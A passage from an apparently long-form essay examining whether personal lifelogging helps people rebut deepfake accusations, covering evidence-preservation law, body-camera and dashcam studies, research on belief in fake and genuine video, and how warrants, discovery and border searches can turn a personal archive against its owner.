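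Some litigants get no remedy even when the other side destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Gonzalez v. Las Vegas Police Dept* (K&L Gates, 2012), a wrongful-arrest case, the police destroyed a surveillance tape that they should have kept. The judge refused to let the jury infer that the tape was unfavourable to the police, because Gonzalez could make his case without it. The department had identified the three employees who processed him and conceded that its initial booking checks had indicated he was not the wanted man.

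*No Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Video* (EDRM, 2025) describes a prisoner named Hobson who planned to sue over a search of his cell. On Friday, 3 June 2022, he put written requests in the prison mailbox, one of which warned of the lawsuit and said he needed the video. The camera system automatically recorded over the footage before staff processed the requests. The court imposed no sanction because it found that the loss had not prejudiced his case.

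Rule 37(e) is a poor fit for recordings that were never made, because there is nothing to lose or preserve. In *Jackson v. Dutra*, for example, a woman who said that police in Nevada had arrested her without good cause sought sanctions because officers had muted their cameras while talking among themselves. Criminal defendants face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith.

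Campaigners have proposed a blunter remedy that they call "no tape, no testimony". The ACLU of Tennessee describes a model jury instruction under which jurors could discount or disregard an officer's testimony if they thought the officer had no good reason for failing to record. Fan doubts that jury instructions can do much alone, since 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state felony convictions come from guilty pleas.

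She proposes that judges act before trial. They could exclude partial recordings, draw inferences in the defendant's favour from missing ones, and use facts gathered across cases to identify officers or units with a pattern of failures. Her proposals focus on fairness to the defendant rather than on blame. If judges had to assign blame, she argues, they would need to hold a small trial in each case over whether an officer forgot to record, had a faulty camera or deliberately switched it off, and many would avoid the question.

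Applying these remedies to a private person would be harsh. The police have to record under their own rules and control the evidence that an arrested person needs, while the councillor has no duty to film dinner. But excluding partial recordings is sensible for anyone who chooses where a clip begins. If a councillor produces five minutes from the kitchen and withholds the hour before, accepting the clip would mean giving the councillor more trust than Fan would give the police.

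Footage that survives may still be hard to obtain. In February 2026 a judge in Washington, DC, had to order the city to hand over body-camera recordings to the plaintiff in *Kabas v. District of Columbia* (2026).

### Thirty seconds in Baltimore

Many body cameras film before the officer presses the record button. They hold the latest footage in a small memory, called a buffer, and continually overwrite the oldest part. When the officer starts recording, the camera saves the contents of the buffer as the opening seconds of the video. The Axon cameras that Baltimore police used in 2017 buffered 30 seconds of video without sound.

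Officer Richard Pinheiro apparently did not know that his camera's buffer saved footage from before he switched it on. On 24 January 2017 the camera recorded him putting a bag of pills into a can in a pile of rubbish and walking back to two other officers, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. He then switched the camera on, returned to the rubbish and "found" the drugs.

The man they arrested spent months in jail because he could not pay $50,000 bail. BuzzFeed News' *A Baltimore Cop Who Was Caught On Video Apparently Planting Drugs* reports that he almost pleaded guilty before the video came to light. Prosecutors released him only after the public defender's office sent them the footage in July. The office told MPR News that prosecutors called Pinheiro to testify in another case the following week without disclosing the video (*Baltimore police caught planting drugs in body cam footage, public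 defender says*, 2017). Pinheiro was a witness in about 53 active cases at the time.

Pinheiro said at his trial that he had found the drugs earlier, while his camera was off, and had put them back and re-enacted the search to avoid trouble for forgetting to record. The court found him guilty of misconduct and fabricating evidence, according to CBS News' *Officer Accused Of Planting Drugs Found Guilty Of Fabricating Evidence*. He received a suspended sentence. BET's *Baltimore Police Officer Remains On Force Despite Fabricating Drug Evidence* reports that he stayed on the force in a desk job while prosecutors dropped cases that relied on his work.

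If Pinheiro's story was true, he resembles the innocent councillor who uses AI to fill a missing twenty minutes. He had a gap in his footage, expected people to hold it against him, and destroyed his credibility by staging a replacement. If his story was false, he used the camera to make planted drugs look like a real find. Either way, the footage of the "discovery" was unaltered, so signatures and hashes would not have exposed the staging.

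The buffer exposed him because he could not control it. A wearer who decides when recording starts can stage a scene first. But a thirty-second buffer is a small safeguard, because an officer who knew about it could stage the scene and then wait half a minute before pressing the button.

Some Motorola and Axon police cameras now keep much more, storing background video for hours or longer so that authorised staff can later retrieve scenes the officer never chose to record. This is the closest police equivalent of a lifelog. The background video may have no sound, and the camera eventually overwrites it, so someone must request it in time. Hobson could not do that from prison.

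Fan favours automatic activation, which leaves less to the officer's memory or choice. A camera can start when an officer draws a weapon or turns on a patrol car's emergency lights. These triggers work for the police because a dangerous encounter often has a recognisable beginning. No sensor could start a camera in the same way on an evening for which a stranger will later fabricate a bribe, because there is no event to detect.

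### Complaints, charges and convictions

The best-known test of body cameras took place in Washington, DC. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock worked with the city's police department to randomly assign 2,224 officers to wear cameras or go without. Random assignment matters because officers who volunteer for cameras may already behave differently. They reported in 2019 that the effects on use of force, civilian complaints and court outcomes were all very small and statistically insignificant.

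The trial may have missed some effects because officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, and may have behaved as if they were being recorded too. The result could also differ in a department with more misconduct to prevent. But the trial included many officers, and its finding is strong evidence against the hope that cameras would transform everyday policing.

Later evidence is mixed. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2020 and found no consistent effect on officers' use of force, though complaints seemed to fall. That decline could mean that officers behaved better, that people made fewer false complaints, or that people with genuine grievances thought the police would use the video against them.

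How officers use the cameras may explain some of the differences. Fan cites an analysis of ten randomised experiments in which use of force fell among officers who followed the recording protocol and rose among those who wore cameras but did not follow it. But officers who ignore recording rules may also be more inclined to use force, or may face more violent situations in which they forget to record, so the cameras may not have caused this pattern.

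Studies of prosecutions are closer to the councillor's problem because they test whether a recording helps to prove something. Researchers compared domestic violence cases in Phoenix, Arizona, with and without body cameras. Prosecutors filed charges in about 38 percent of the camera cases and 26 percent of the others. Defendants pleaded guilty in 4.4 percent of the camera cases and 1.2 percent of the others. The researchers did not assign individual cases at random, so officers with cameras may have handled stronger ones.

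The Phoenix result is still plausible. Victims of domestic violence often withdraw or change their accounts, and a recording made at the scene can preserve evidence of injuries and statements that would otherwise depend on later testimony. The DC trial combined many kinds of case, and video may have added little in most of them. If recordings help mainly where the other evidence is weak, a lifelog should matter most to someone with no witnesses.

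None of these studies measures how often a recording saves a person from a false accusation. Such cases could be too rare to change the averages and still matter a great deal to the few people involved. The prosecution studies also concern cameras aimed at someone other than the person recording. A body camera rarely shows the officer wearing it, and The Appeal's *Beyond unhelpful* reports that this may make viewers more lenient towards the officer.

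### Dashcams

Many private drivers already record continuously for use in disputes. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, two cars had collided in Magdeburg while turning left in adjacent lanes. Each driver said the other had strayed out of lane. A court-appointed expert concluded that both accounts were technically possible, so the claimant offered his dashcam recording. The lower courts refused to use it, and the first awarded him half his damages.

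The Federal Court overturned that result on 15 May 2018 (case VI ZR 233/17). It agreed that the claimant had broken data protection law by filming his whole journey without a specific reason. He could have used a camera that overwrote its footage at short intervals and saved it permanently only after a collision or sudden braking. Such a camera works like the Baltimore buffer, except that a sensor triggers the permanent save.

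The court could still admit the recording despite the breach, because German civil courts weigh the interests on both sides. Here the claimant's interest in proving his case outweighed the other driver's privacy. The collision happened on a public road, where anyone could have watched it. Accidents happen quickly and often leave little reliable evidence. After a collision, drivers must also identify themselves and their vehicles to each other, so the recording revealed little that the other driver was entitled to hide.

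The decision is far more encouraging for someone who already has a recording than for someone deciding whether to start a lifelog. The court left open penalties for unlawful filming, so a driver could win the lawsuit and still pay a fine. Its reasoning also depended heavily on the filming having taken place on a public road. A recording of dinner guests in the councillor's kitchen would intrude on them far more, and a German court could well weigh the interests differently.

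The evidence that dashcams defeat false claims is weaker than their reputation suggests. In a survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police in the early 2000s, American police agencies reported that video from patrol cars had cleared the officer in 93 percent of the complaints where it was available and supported the complaint in 5 percent. The agencies had investigated their own officers. The survey also does not show that 93 percent of complainants were lying, because a complaint can fail when the camera missed the important moment or when the conduct was unpleasant but within the rules.

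Private dashcam footage is also shared selectively. Drivers will send their insurer a clip of another car reversing into them but have little reason to mention one that shows their own mistake. The clips insurers receive will therefore make dashcams look better at exposing false claims than they are.

It is also easier to settle a dispute with a dashcam than with a lifelog. After a collision, the driver knows which seconds to save and when and where the disputed event happened, and anyone can compare the video with the damage to the two cars. The councillor, however, may not learn which evening matters until months later, when the bribery video appears.

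## Do people believe a genuine recording once a fake is in circulation?

Even if the councillor's camera ran all through Tuesday evening and nobody has altered the footage, the councillor still has to persuade people who have seen the bribery video. In court, jurors will watch both recordings and hear arguments about them. Most of the public will see the bribery video first and may never see the kitchen footage.

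### Telling real from fake by eye

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested whether people can tell authentic material from AI-generated material, as courts ask them to. They had 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They did no better than chance on images and audio, and worse than chance on video and text.

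Participants were too ready to accept fake images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. These errors would hurt the councillor, whose evidence is a genuine video, and people targeted with fake audio, as the Maryland principal Eric Eiswert was.

Legal training made no difference. That slightly weakens Daniel Capra's argument that judges will become better than jurors at resolving these disputes, at least if judges rely on looking and listening. Participants were also most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately. They became less confident after finishing the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each had done. *As Good as a Coin Toss* likewise puts people's chance of detecting synthetic media online at about 50 percent.

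If viewers can't tell real videos from fakes better than chance, they should give hardly any weight to whether the bribery video looks real. In the worked example, "it looks real to me" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the viewer who was 80 percent sure because the video was convincing had no good reason to be. Looking real doesn't help the kitchen footage either, so the councillor has to rely on signatures, timestamps and witnesses.

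Jurors would have more information than these participants did, since a trial adds testimony, metadata and cross-examination. Asking participants to look for fakes may also have made them suspicious of everything, which could explain some of their rejections of genuine videos. But a juror who has just heard a lawyer say "deepfake" is probably similarly suspicious.

Wang and his co-authors would let an opponent trigger the higher standard of proof by giving a specific reason to suspect AI. That seems easier to satisfy than the first step of draft Rule 901(c). They also want courts to routinely consider provenance, chain of custody and expert help. A lifelogger with a signed archive would be better prepared for this than most people, though their proposal would also make the archive easier to challenge.

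### Disagreement about genuine footage

Jurors can accept that a video is genuine and still disagree about what it shows. In March 2001 police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding, and he fled. After about six minutes, Officer Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car. The crash left Harris paralysed, and he sued.

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Harris. The majority held that police video of a car chase discredited his account so thoroughly that no reasonable jury could believe it. The Court put the video on its website and invited the public to watch. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

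Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) took up the Court's invitation in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* by giving about 1,350 Americans a list of undisputed facts and showing them the video of the chase. Participants then rated how much danger Harris had caused, who was more at fault, and whether the danger justified ramming his car.

A substantial majority agreed with the Court. But African Americans, low-income workers, residents of the Northeast, liberals and Democrats tended to take Harris's side. People with egalitarian values were much more likely to see the police as the source of the danger. Kahan and colleagues attribute the split to people's tendency to settle disputed facts in ways that support their own group.

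This problem is smaller for an alibi than for most recordings, because viewers of any politics can tell a kitchen from a hotel across town. It is larger when people dispute what someone said or meant. If the councillor's pendant recorded the councillor saying "we'd be very grateful" in the real conversation with the developer, supporters may hear ordinary politeness and opponents a request for money.

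Camera position also affects how viewers judge what they see. In 2019 Broderick Turner and colleagues reported eight experiments, with 2,119 participants, that compared body-camera and dashcam video of the same incidents. Viewers of the body-camera version, which showed less of the officer, thought the officer's actions were less intentional.

A lifelogger wearing a chest camera would probably benefit in the same way after a scuffle, though an opponent could fairly reply that footage from a worn camera favours the wearer. A fake that appears to be filmed from across the room has the opposite effect for the councillor, because it shows them in full view.

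### Does it pay to call a real video fake?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a clip instead.

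Some participants then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the clip a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

Falsely calling a written report misinformation reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read the story without any reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read the false claim.

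The lie raised support in only one of the four tests with video. That was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations after a video, compared with 0.21 after a written report.

This is some of the best evidence for self-recording. An employee who has a video of a manager's threat should be better protected against a denial than one who only wrote it down. But the experiments took place before ordinary people could easily make convincing AI video, and awareness of deepfakes was already growing. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent in its replication 21 months later.

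*The Authentication Illusion* more recently found that people dismiss genuine video too readily, which suggests that video may have lost some of this protection. The comparison is rough, because sorting clips in a test is different from deciding whether to support a politician.

In a separate experiment using written reports, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. The difference between that claim and a simple "I didn't say it" was too small to be statistically significant, so liars may gain no more today than they did before deepfakes.

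Schiff and colleagues point out that viewers' trust in video could also hurt people who tell the truth, because a politician who correctly calls a video a deepfake may gain as little as one who lies about it. The councillor would therefore need more than a denial, and someone else may have to deliver the rebuttal. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim erased the small gain in support the claim had produced.

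### Viewers who know the video is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a case much like the councillor's. They made a one-minute deepfake in which a hidden camera in a bar appears to catch a fictional local official admitting he took a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 Americans watched it after reading a warning that it was a deepfake. Another 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

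Of the 75 people who saw the warning, 52 said afterwards that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the comparison group, 12 of 100 drew that conclusion from the video.

A second experiment used the same deepfake, and a third showed British participants an AI-generated vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Of the people who believed a warning that the video was fake, 45 percent in the second experiment and 50 percent in the third relied on it anyway. If the same held for the councillor, and eight in ten viewers accepted that the bribery video was fake, about four of those eight would still hold it against the councillor.

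These figures may exaggerate the problem. The official was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond what the video showed. Some may have judged him as they would a character in a film, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such an effect. The groups who accepted the warning were also small.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, have since found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Clark and Lewandowsky also co-wrote this paper, so it was not an independent replication. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman says she saw a local politician at the wheel.

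A warning reduced how guilty participants thought the politician was, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the woman had fraud convictions. The warning and the information about her convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest an explanation that favours self-recording. When someone hears that an accusation is false, their account of the event no longer has a culprit. People dislike such gaps and may keep using the false information to fill them.

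Telling people only that the video is fake leaves a gap of this kind, because they still don't know what the councillor was doing on Tuesday evening. Adding that the councillor was at home, helping with homework, fills that gap, but it doesn't explain who made the video or why. The police eventually explained both in Eiswert's case. Neither team showed participants a genuine recording that contradicted the fake, so these experiments did not measure how much a lifelog would add to a warning.

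The councillor also needs someone whose word the audience will accept. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a label does not help people spot the flaws in a fake. They have to trust whoever issued the label, and may dismiss it as politically biased.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 62 percent of the people who thought the video was fake gave some feature of the video as a reason, and only 42 percent mentioned the warning. Many viewers apparently trust their own judgment of a video more than an official label, even though that judgment is unreliable. They might also trust it more than a certificate from the councillor's lifelogging company.

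A false label can also make people doubt a genuine recording. Clark and Lewandowsky made a real version of the bribery confession with an actor. When it carried no warning, 35 of 39 viewers thought the official guilty because of it. When a warning falsely called it a deepfake, 25 of 38 did. A false label on the influencer's real confession had no significant effect. Still, a platform that mistook the kitchen footage for a fake could seriously harm the councillor.

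A person's reputation may suffer even among people who reject the fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research on American and Dutch viewers in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The harm largely faded within a week, though it might last longer in a real scandal, where rivals would keep showing the video. If the harm fades that quickly, an alibi matters most for decisions made within days, such as how to vote or whether to suspend someone.

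### Getting the alibi out in time

Those early decisions are the hardest for a lifelogger to influence, as Boneh and colleagues concede in Bernie's case. *Deep Fakes* gives the example of a fake, released the night before an election, in which a candidate makes an inflammatory statement. The candidate might find the genuine footage within an hour, but many people would vote without seeing it.

A correction can fail even when it appears on the fake itself. In August 2025 the American television host Chris Cuomo believed a deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that was prominently labelled as AI-generated. Tech Policy Press recounts that he deleted his post but still demanded that she disavow what she had appeared to say.

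None of the pendant and camera makers mentioned so far seems to advertise the kind of rapid verification with platforms that Chesney and Citron imagined. The nearest thing may be a tool that YouTube began offering creators in October 2025, which searches for videos that appear to use an AI version of a creator's face. The creator can then ask YouTube to remove them. To use the tool, creators have to verify their identity but do not need an alibi.

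With a standing arrangement between platforms and a lifelogging company, one successful alibi could help platforms block every later copy of the same fake. Chesney and Citron accept that software can automatically block a video if a platform has already taken due care and found an identical one to be fraudulent. People who changed the file slightly might still get round the block.

But Chesney and Citron also want platforms to notify the person who posted a video and give them a meaningful chance to challenge its removal, which takes time. A platform that removed a video within minutes would have to act before hearing from that person. A politician who really took a bribe could then get the genuine video taken down by submitting a forged recording of an evening at home.

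The platform could instead leave the video up with a note that the councillor disputes it and has supplied footage. This would be fairer to the person who posted it, but judging by Clark and Lewandowsky's evidence, many viewers would still hold the video against the councillor.

### Harms that do not depend on belief

A lifelog does little to help someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake. The people who make and share these videos often know they are fake, and some advertise them as fakes. The victim suffers because others are watching a sexual image of them that they never agreed to, and because colleagues or classmates may have seen it. Proof that the victim was somewhere else would not change this, and publishing that proof could draw more attention to the video. An alibi helps only if somebody, such as an employer or an opponent in a custody dispute, claims that the video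 is real.

Most victims need platforms to take the material down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including realistic AI forgeries, within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims have to state that they did not consent, but they don't have to show where they were.

Live voice fraud does depend on the victim believing the fake, but only for a few minutes. A thief clones a finance director's voice, calls an employee and asks for an urgent transfer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A lifelog could have proved that the real officer was not on the call, but the money was already gone when the employee checked with head office, and after that nobody disputed that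 the officer had been faked.

Hanging up and ringing the officer back on a known number before sending any money would have protected the employee better. A recording may still help the employee afterwards by showing the company, its insurer or the police how convincing the deception was, but only the call needs to be recorded for that.

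## Can the archive be used against the person who keeps it?

The councillor keeps an archive to answer accusations, but other people can use it as evidence against the councillor. Police can get a warrant for it, a former spouse can demand it in a lawsuit, and a border officer may be able to search the camera without suspecting any wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court has recently made archives like this harder for police to obtain, but litigants in civil cases still have broad access.

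### A warrant for the camera

The most direct way for police to get the archive is a search warrant for the councillor's camera, phone and hard drives. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and specify what they want to search and seize. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone even after lawfully taking it from someone they have arrested. The same reasoning should cover a wearable camera.

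Offering an alibi may make a warrant easier to get. If the councillor gives prosecutors five minutes of kitchen footage, they learn that a camera was running on Tuesday. If they still believe the bribe happened, the rest of that day's footage is an obvious place to look for evidence.

Locking the device gives some protection. The Fifth Amendment prevents the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, and courts apply it to acts that reveal what a person knows. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, quotes a ruling that making a suspect decrypt files would be "tantamount to testimony". Other courts have agreed, but some will order a suspect to enter a passcode if the police can already show the suspect knows it.

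Courts disagree about fingerprints too. In *United States v. Payne*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed police to unlock a phone with the suspect's thumb. According to 9to5Mac, the judges reasoned that this took "no cognitive exertion" and that officers could have done it while he was unconscious. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* reports that several lower courts have taken the same view.

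The appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown* in January 2025. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025) explains that the court held that making Brown unlock his phone was testimonial because it revealed that he knew how to open it. The Ninth Circuit had itself warned against applying *Payne* to every biometric lock. A lifelogger who wants the most protection should therefore use a long passcode and switch off fingerprint unlocking.

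Even then, the Fifth Amendment protects only the act of unlocking. The councillor made the recordings voluntarily, so they are not forced testimony. Police can use the recordings if they break the lock or find a copy elsewhere. Other countries may offer less protection. British police can obtain a notice under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requiring a person to unlock data, and refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in some cases.

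### An order to the company

If a company stores the recordings in a form it can read, police can get them from the company without unlocking anything. For decades, they often did not need a warrant for a company's records. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a business can no longer reasonably expect it to stay private from the government. The US Supreme Court developed the rule in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers.

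The 2018 draft of *Deep Fakes* predicted that this doctrine would give investigators fairly easy access to commercial life logs. That year the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States*, in which police had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining these records was a search, because they gave "an intimate window into a person's life". In the published article, Chesney and Citron concluded that police would probably need a warrant for a life log.

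The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, issued on 29 June 2026, gives that conclusion much stronger support. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone within a chosen area. Google searched its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery, and eventually gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. According to the decision's official summary, obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search even though the data covered only about two hours.

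The Court's reasons apply even more strongly to a lifelog. Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within roughly 20 metres. A lifelogger's camera might record continuously for sixteen hours, and it shows what the wearer was doing as well as where. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, highlights a passage in which Justice Elena Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal that its user consults and can edit. Kagan also compared it to photographs and documents that people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

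However, the Court ruled only on location data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) expects courts to protect other material that users treat as their own, but notes that the third-party doctrine survives. Pennsylvania's highest court applied that doctrine in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), holding that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon reports. A lifelog seems much closer to a photograph album than to a search query, so police would be unwise to search one without a warrant.

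Police may also need a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts access to customers' stored messages and files. In its brief in *Chatrie*, Google argued that the Act already reflected a warrant requirement for Location History. But the Act's rules for storage companies apply only if the company has no right to use the contents for other purposes. They might not cover a pendant maker whose terms let it train AI on customers' conversations.

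A warrant requirement does not fully protect the person who keeps the archive. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from his victory, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. The Supreme Court left open whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. If it can, police could ask a lifelogging company for footage from every camera near a crime, and a customer who had only walked past could become a suspect.

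A personal archive can make its owner look guilty, as happened to a man who logged his bicycle rides. In January 2020 Google told Zachary McCoy of Gainesville, Florida, that police wanted data from his account. He checked his exercise app and found that he had ridden past a burgled house three times on the day of the crime. He had been doing laps of his neighbourhood, as he often did, and the log also helped to explain his route. His lawyer challenged the warrant, and the authorities withdrew it and accepted that he was not the burglar. He needed his parents' savings to pay the lawyer.

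### From one clip to 240 hours

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over material before trial, a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 34 covers images and sound recordings under a party's control, even if a company stores them. The Stored Communications Act generally stops the company from giving a customer's recordings to a private litigant, but a judge can order the customer to retrieve them.

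Many state courts, which handle disputes over children, have similar rules. Suppose the councillor's marriage ends and the husband gives a family court a deepfake audio clip in which the councillor seems to threaten their child on a Sunday evening in March. The councillor answers it with five minutes of genuine video, including sound, of a bedtime story at seven o'clock.

The husband's lawyer points out that the threat could have come at half past seven and asks for everything from five o'clock to nine. The judge agrees, so the councillor hands over 48 five-minute segments instead of one. They contain no threat, but they show the councillor pouring a third glass of wine and telling a friend on the phone, "Some nights I can't cope."

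A custody judge has to decide what arrangement is best for the child, so a parent's drinking matters whether or not the audio is fake. The husband now asks for six months of footage. The councillor objects that this is excessive and would expose friends and constituents who have nothing to do with the case. The judge compromises by ordering footage from five to nine on the last 60 evenings that the child was at home and restricting who may watch it. The order covers 240 hours, 2,880 times as much as the councillor first chose to show.

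The software that would help the councillor find an alibi in an archive can also help the husband find every evening with a wine bottle on the table, so the councillor can no longer object as forcefully that nobody has time to review so much video. Transcripts make the search even easier, because the husband's lawyer can look for a single word in months of conversation.

At the hearing, Rule 106 or a state equivalent prevents the councillor from playing a misleading extract. If the child spent the minutes after the story crying about something the councillor had said, the husband could require the court to hear those minutes too. Rule 106 would not let him add an unrelated evening, but he could offer recordings of other evenings separately, including the councillor's own remarks.

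The councillor also cannot safely delete footage of the worst evenings. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, which may be months before anyone files one. From then on, the councillor must stop the camera's software from automatically erasing relevant footage. The Rule 37(e) penalties that police have faced for losing video also apply to private litigants. The segment numbers that make the archive trustworthy would also show the husband which segments were missing.

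The husband might argue that someone who records their life for use in disputes always expects a dispute. A court would probably require them to have expected a more specific one, but if a damaging fake has appeared, that could easily be enough. If the councillor expects a federal investigation, deleting recordings to obstruct it is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The councillor has disproved the deepfake but may still lose time with the child because of the wine. That could be the right result for the child, and the councillor might have lost more without an archive, with only a denial to offer against the fake. But the councillor could not have known, when releasing the bedtime story, which outcome was more likely.

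Criminal defendants have more freedom to show only the helpful parts of their recordings. When federal prosecutors are entitled to inspect a defendant's recordings before trial, they can generally see only those the defendant plans to use in presenting the defence. They need another legal power, such as a warrant, to get the rest.

### At the border and across it

Border officers need less justification for a search than police elsewhere. In September 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that they may search a traveller's phone without a warrant or reasonable suspicion, as Kalmbacher (2026) reports in *Border agents can search cellphones without a warrant or reasonable suspicion*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, has required reasonable suspicion for a forensic search. A lifelogger's protection therefore depends partly on where they enter the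 country.

A traveller can reduce the risk by leaving the archive at home, but wiping it at the checkpoint can lead to prosecution. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) describes the case of Samuel Tunick of Atlanta, who allegedly gave border agents a passcode that erased his phone. He is charged with destroying property to prevent its seizure, in what may be the first American case of its kind. His lawyers argue that the seizure was unlawful and that the government was really investigating his links to a protest movement.

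Data can also cross a border when its owner stays at home. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains. It lets an authority in one country order a company in another to produce data, without first asking the second country's government to obtain it. Under Article 1, which EU Monitor reproduces, this applies wherever the company stores the data. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that many countries have yet to pass the laws needed to make the system work.

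*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that the EU's e-evidence Regulation covers stored text, voice and video. A company normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or safety. An authority can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A company that refuses without good reason risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

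A judge must issue or approve any order for the contents of an account, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as many ordinary crimes do. The Regulation applies only to criminal cases, so the husband could not use it in the custody dispute, and it doesn't allow live interception of a camera. The country where the company is established or represented can refuse an order that would manifestly breach fundamental rights, but the person whose data is sought may not learn of the order until later.

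Salgado and colleagues also note that authorities can issue orders on behalf of accused people. This could help an innocent person who keeps no lifelog. A suspect in Lyon, for example, might ask for footage that a dinner companion had stored with a company in Dublin.

### Step counts, a pacemaker and camera glasses

Courts have more experience with fitness trackers than with lifelogging cameras. In *State v. Dabate*, one of the best-known cases, Richard Dabate told Connecticut police that an intruder had killed his wife, Connie, in December 2015, but her Fitbit recorded her moving for about an hour after his story implied she had died. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2025. The tracker belonged to the victim, so the case shows that a log can expose a lie told by someone else in the house.

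Ross Compton's case in Ohio is closer to what the councillor fears. Compton said he had woken to find his house on fire in 2016, packed some belongings and thrown them out of a window. Police got a warrant for data from his pacemaker, and a cardiologist doubted that a man in his condition could have done all this in the time he described. A judge allowed prosecutors to use the data, but Compton died before trial. He needed the pacemaker for his health, whereas the councillor would be creating this kind of evidence by choice.

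In *State v. Burch*, a Wisconsin murder case, one man's data helped him and another man's was used against him. After Nicole VanderHeyden's death in 2016, police first suspected her boyfriend, Douglass Detrie. His Fitbit had recorded only about a dozen steps during the hours when she was killed and her body was moved. George Burch, whose DNA was on her sock, told the jury that Detrie was the killer. The step count supported Detrie. Google location data placed Burch's phone near VanderHeyden's home and at the field where her body lay, and the jury convicted him.

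A step count has a weakness as an alibi, because a person can take the tracker off. But Detrie had no reason to plan for a trial in which his steps would matter, unlike someone who records in order to have a defence. His Fitbit data also agreed with other evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2021 and accepted the Fitbit evidence without requiring an expert to explain the device, which is encouraging for people who cannot afford an expert.

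Camera glasses have begun to appear in investigations too. The FBI said in January 2025 that Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who drove a truck into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans, had used Meta glasses to film the French Quarter during an earlier visit. He wore a pair during the attack but did not record with them. Police killed him, so no court had to decide how his recordings could be used against him. No reported case seems yet to have depended on the recordings of someone who wore an AI pendant or camera glasses as a defence against deepfakes.

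### Does an innocent person gain more than they lose?

The natural reply is that an innocent person should welcome a search. Detrie's Fitbit helped him, and when FBI agents wrongly suspected the artist Hasan Elahi of involvement in terrorism in 2002, the calendar on his handheld computer helped him answer many of their questions. Elahi later began publishing his location and photographs of his daily life so that the authorities could check on him whenever they liked.

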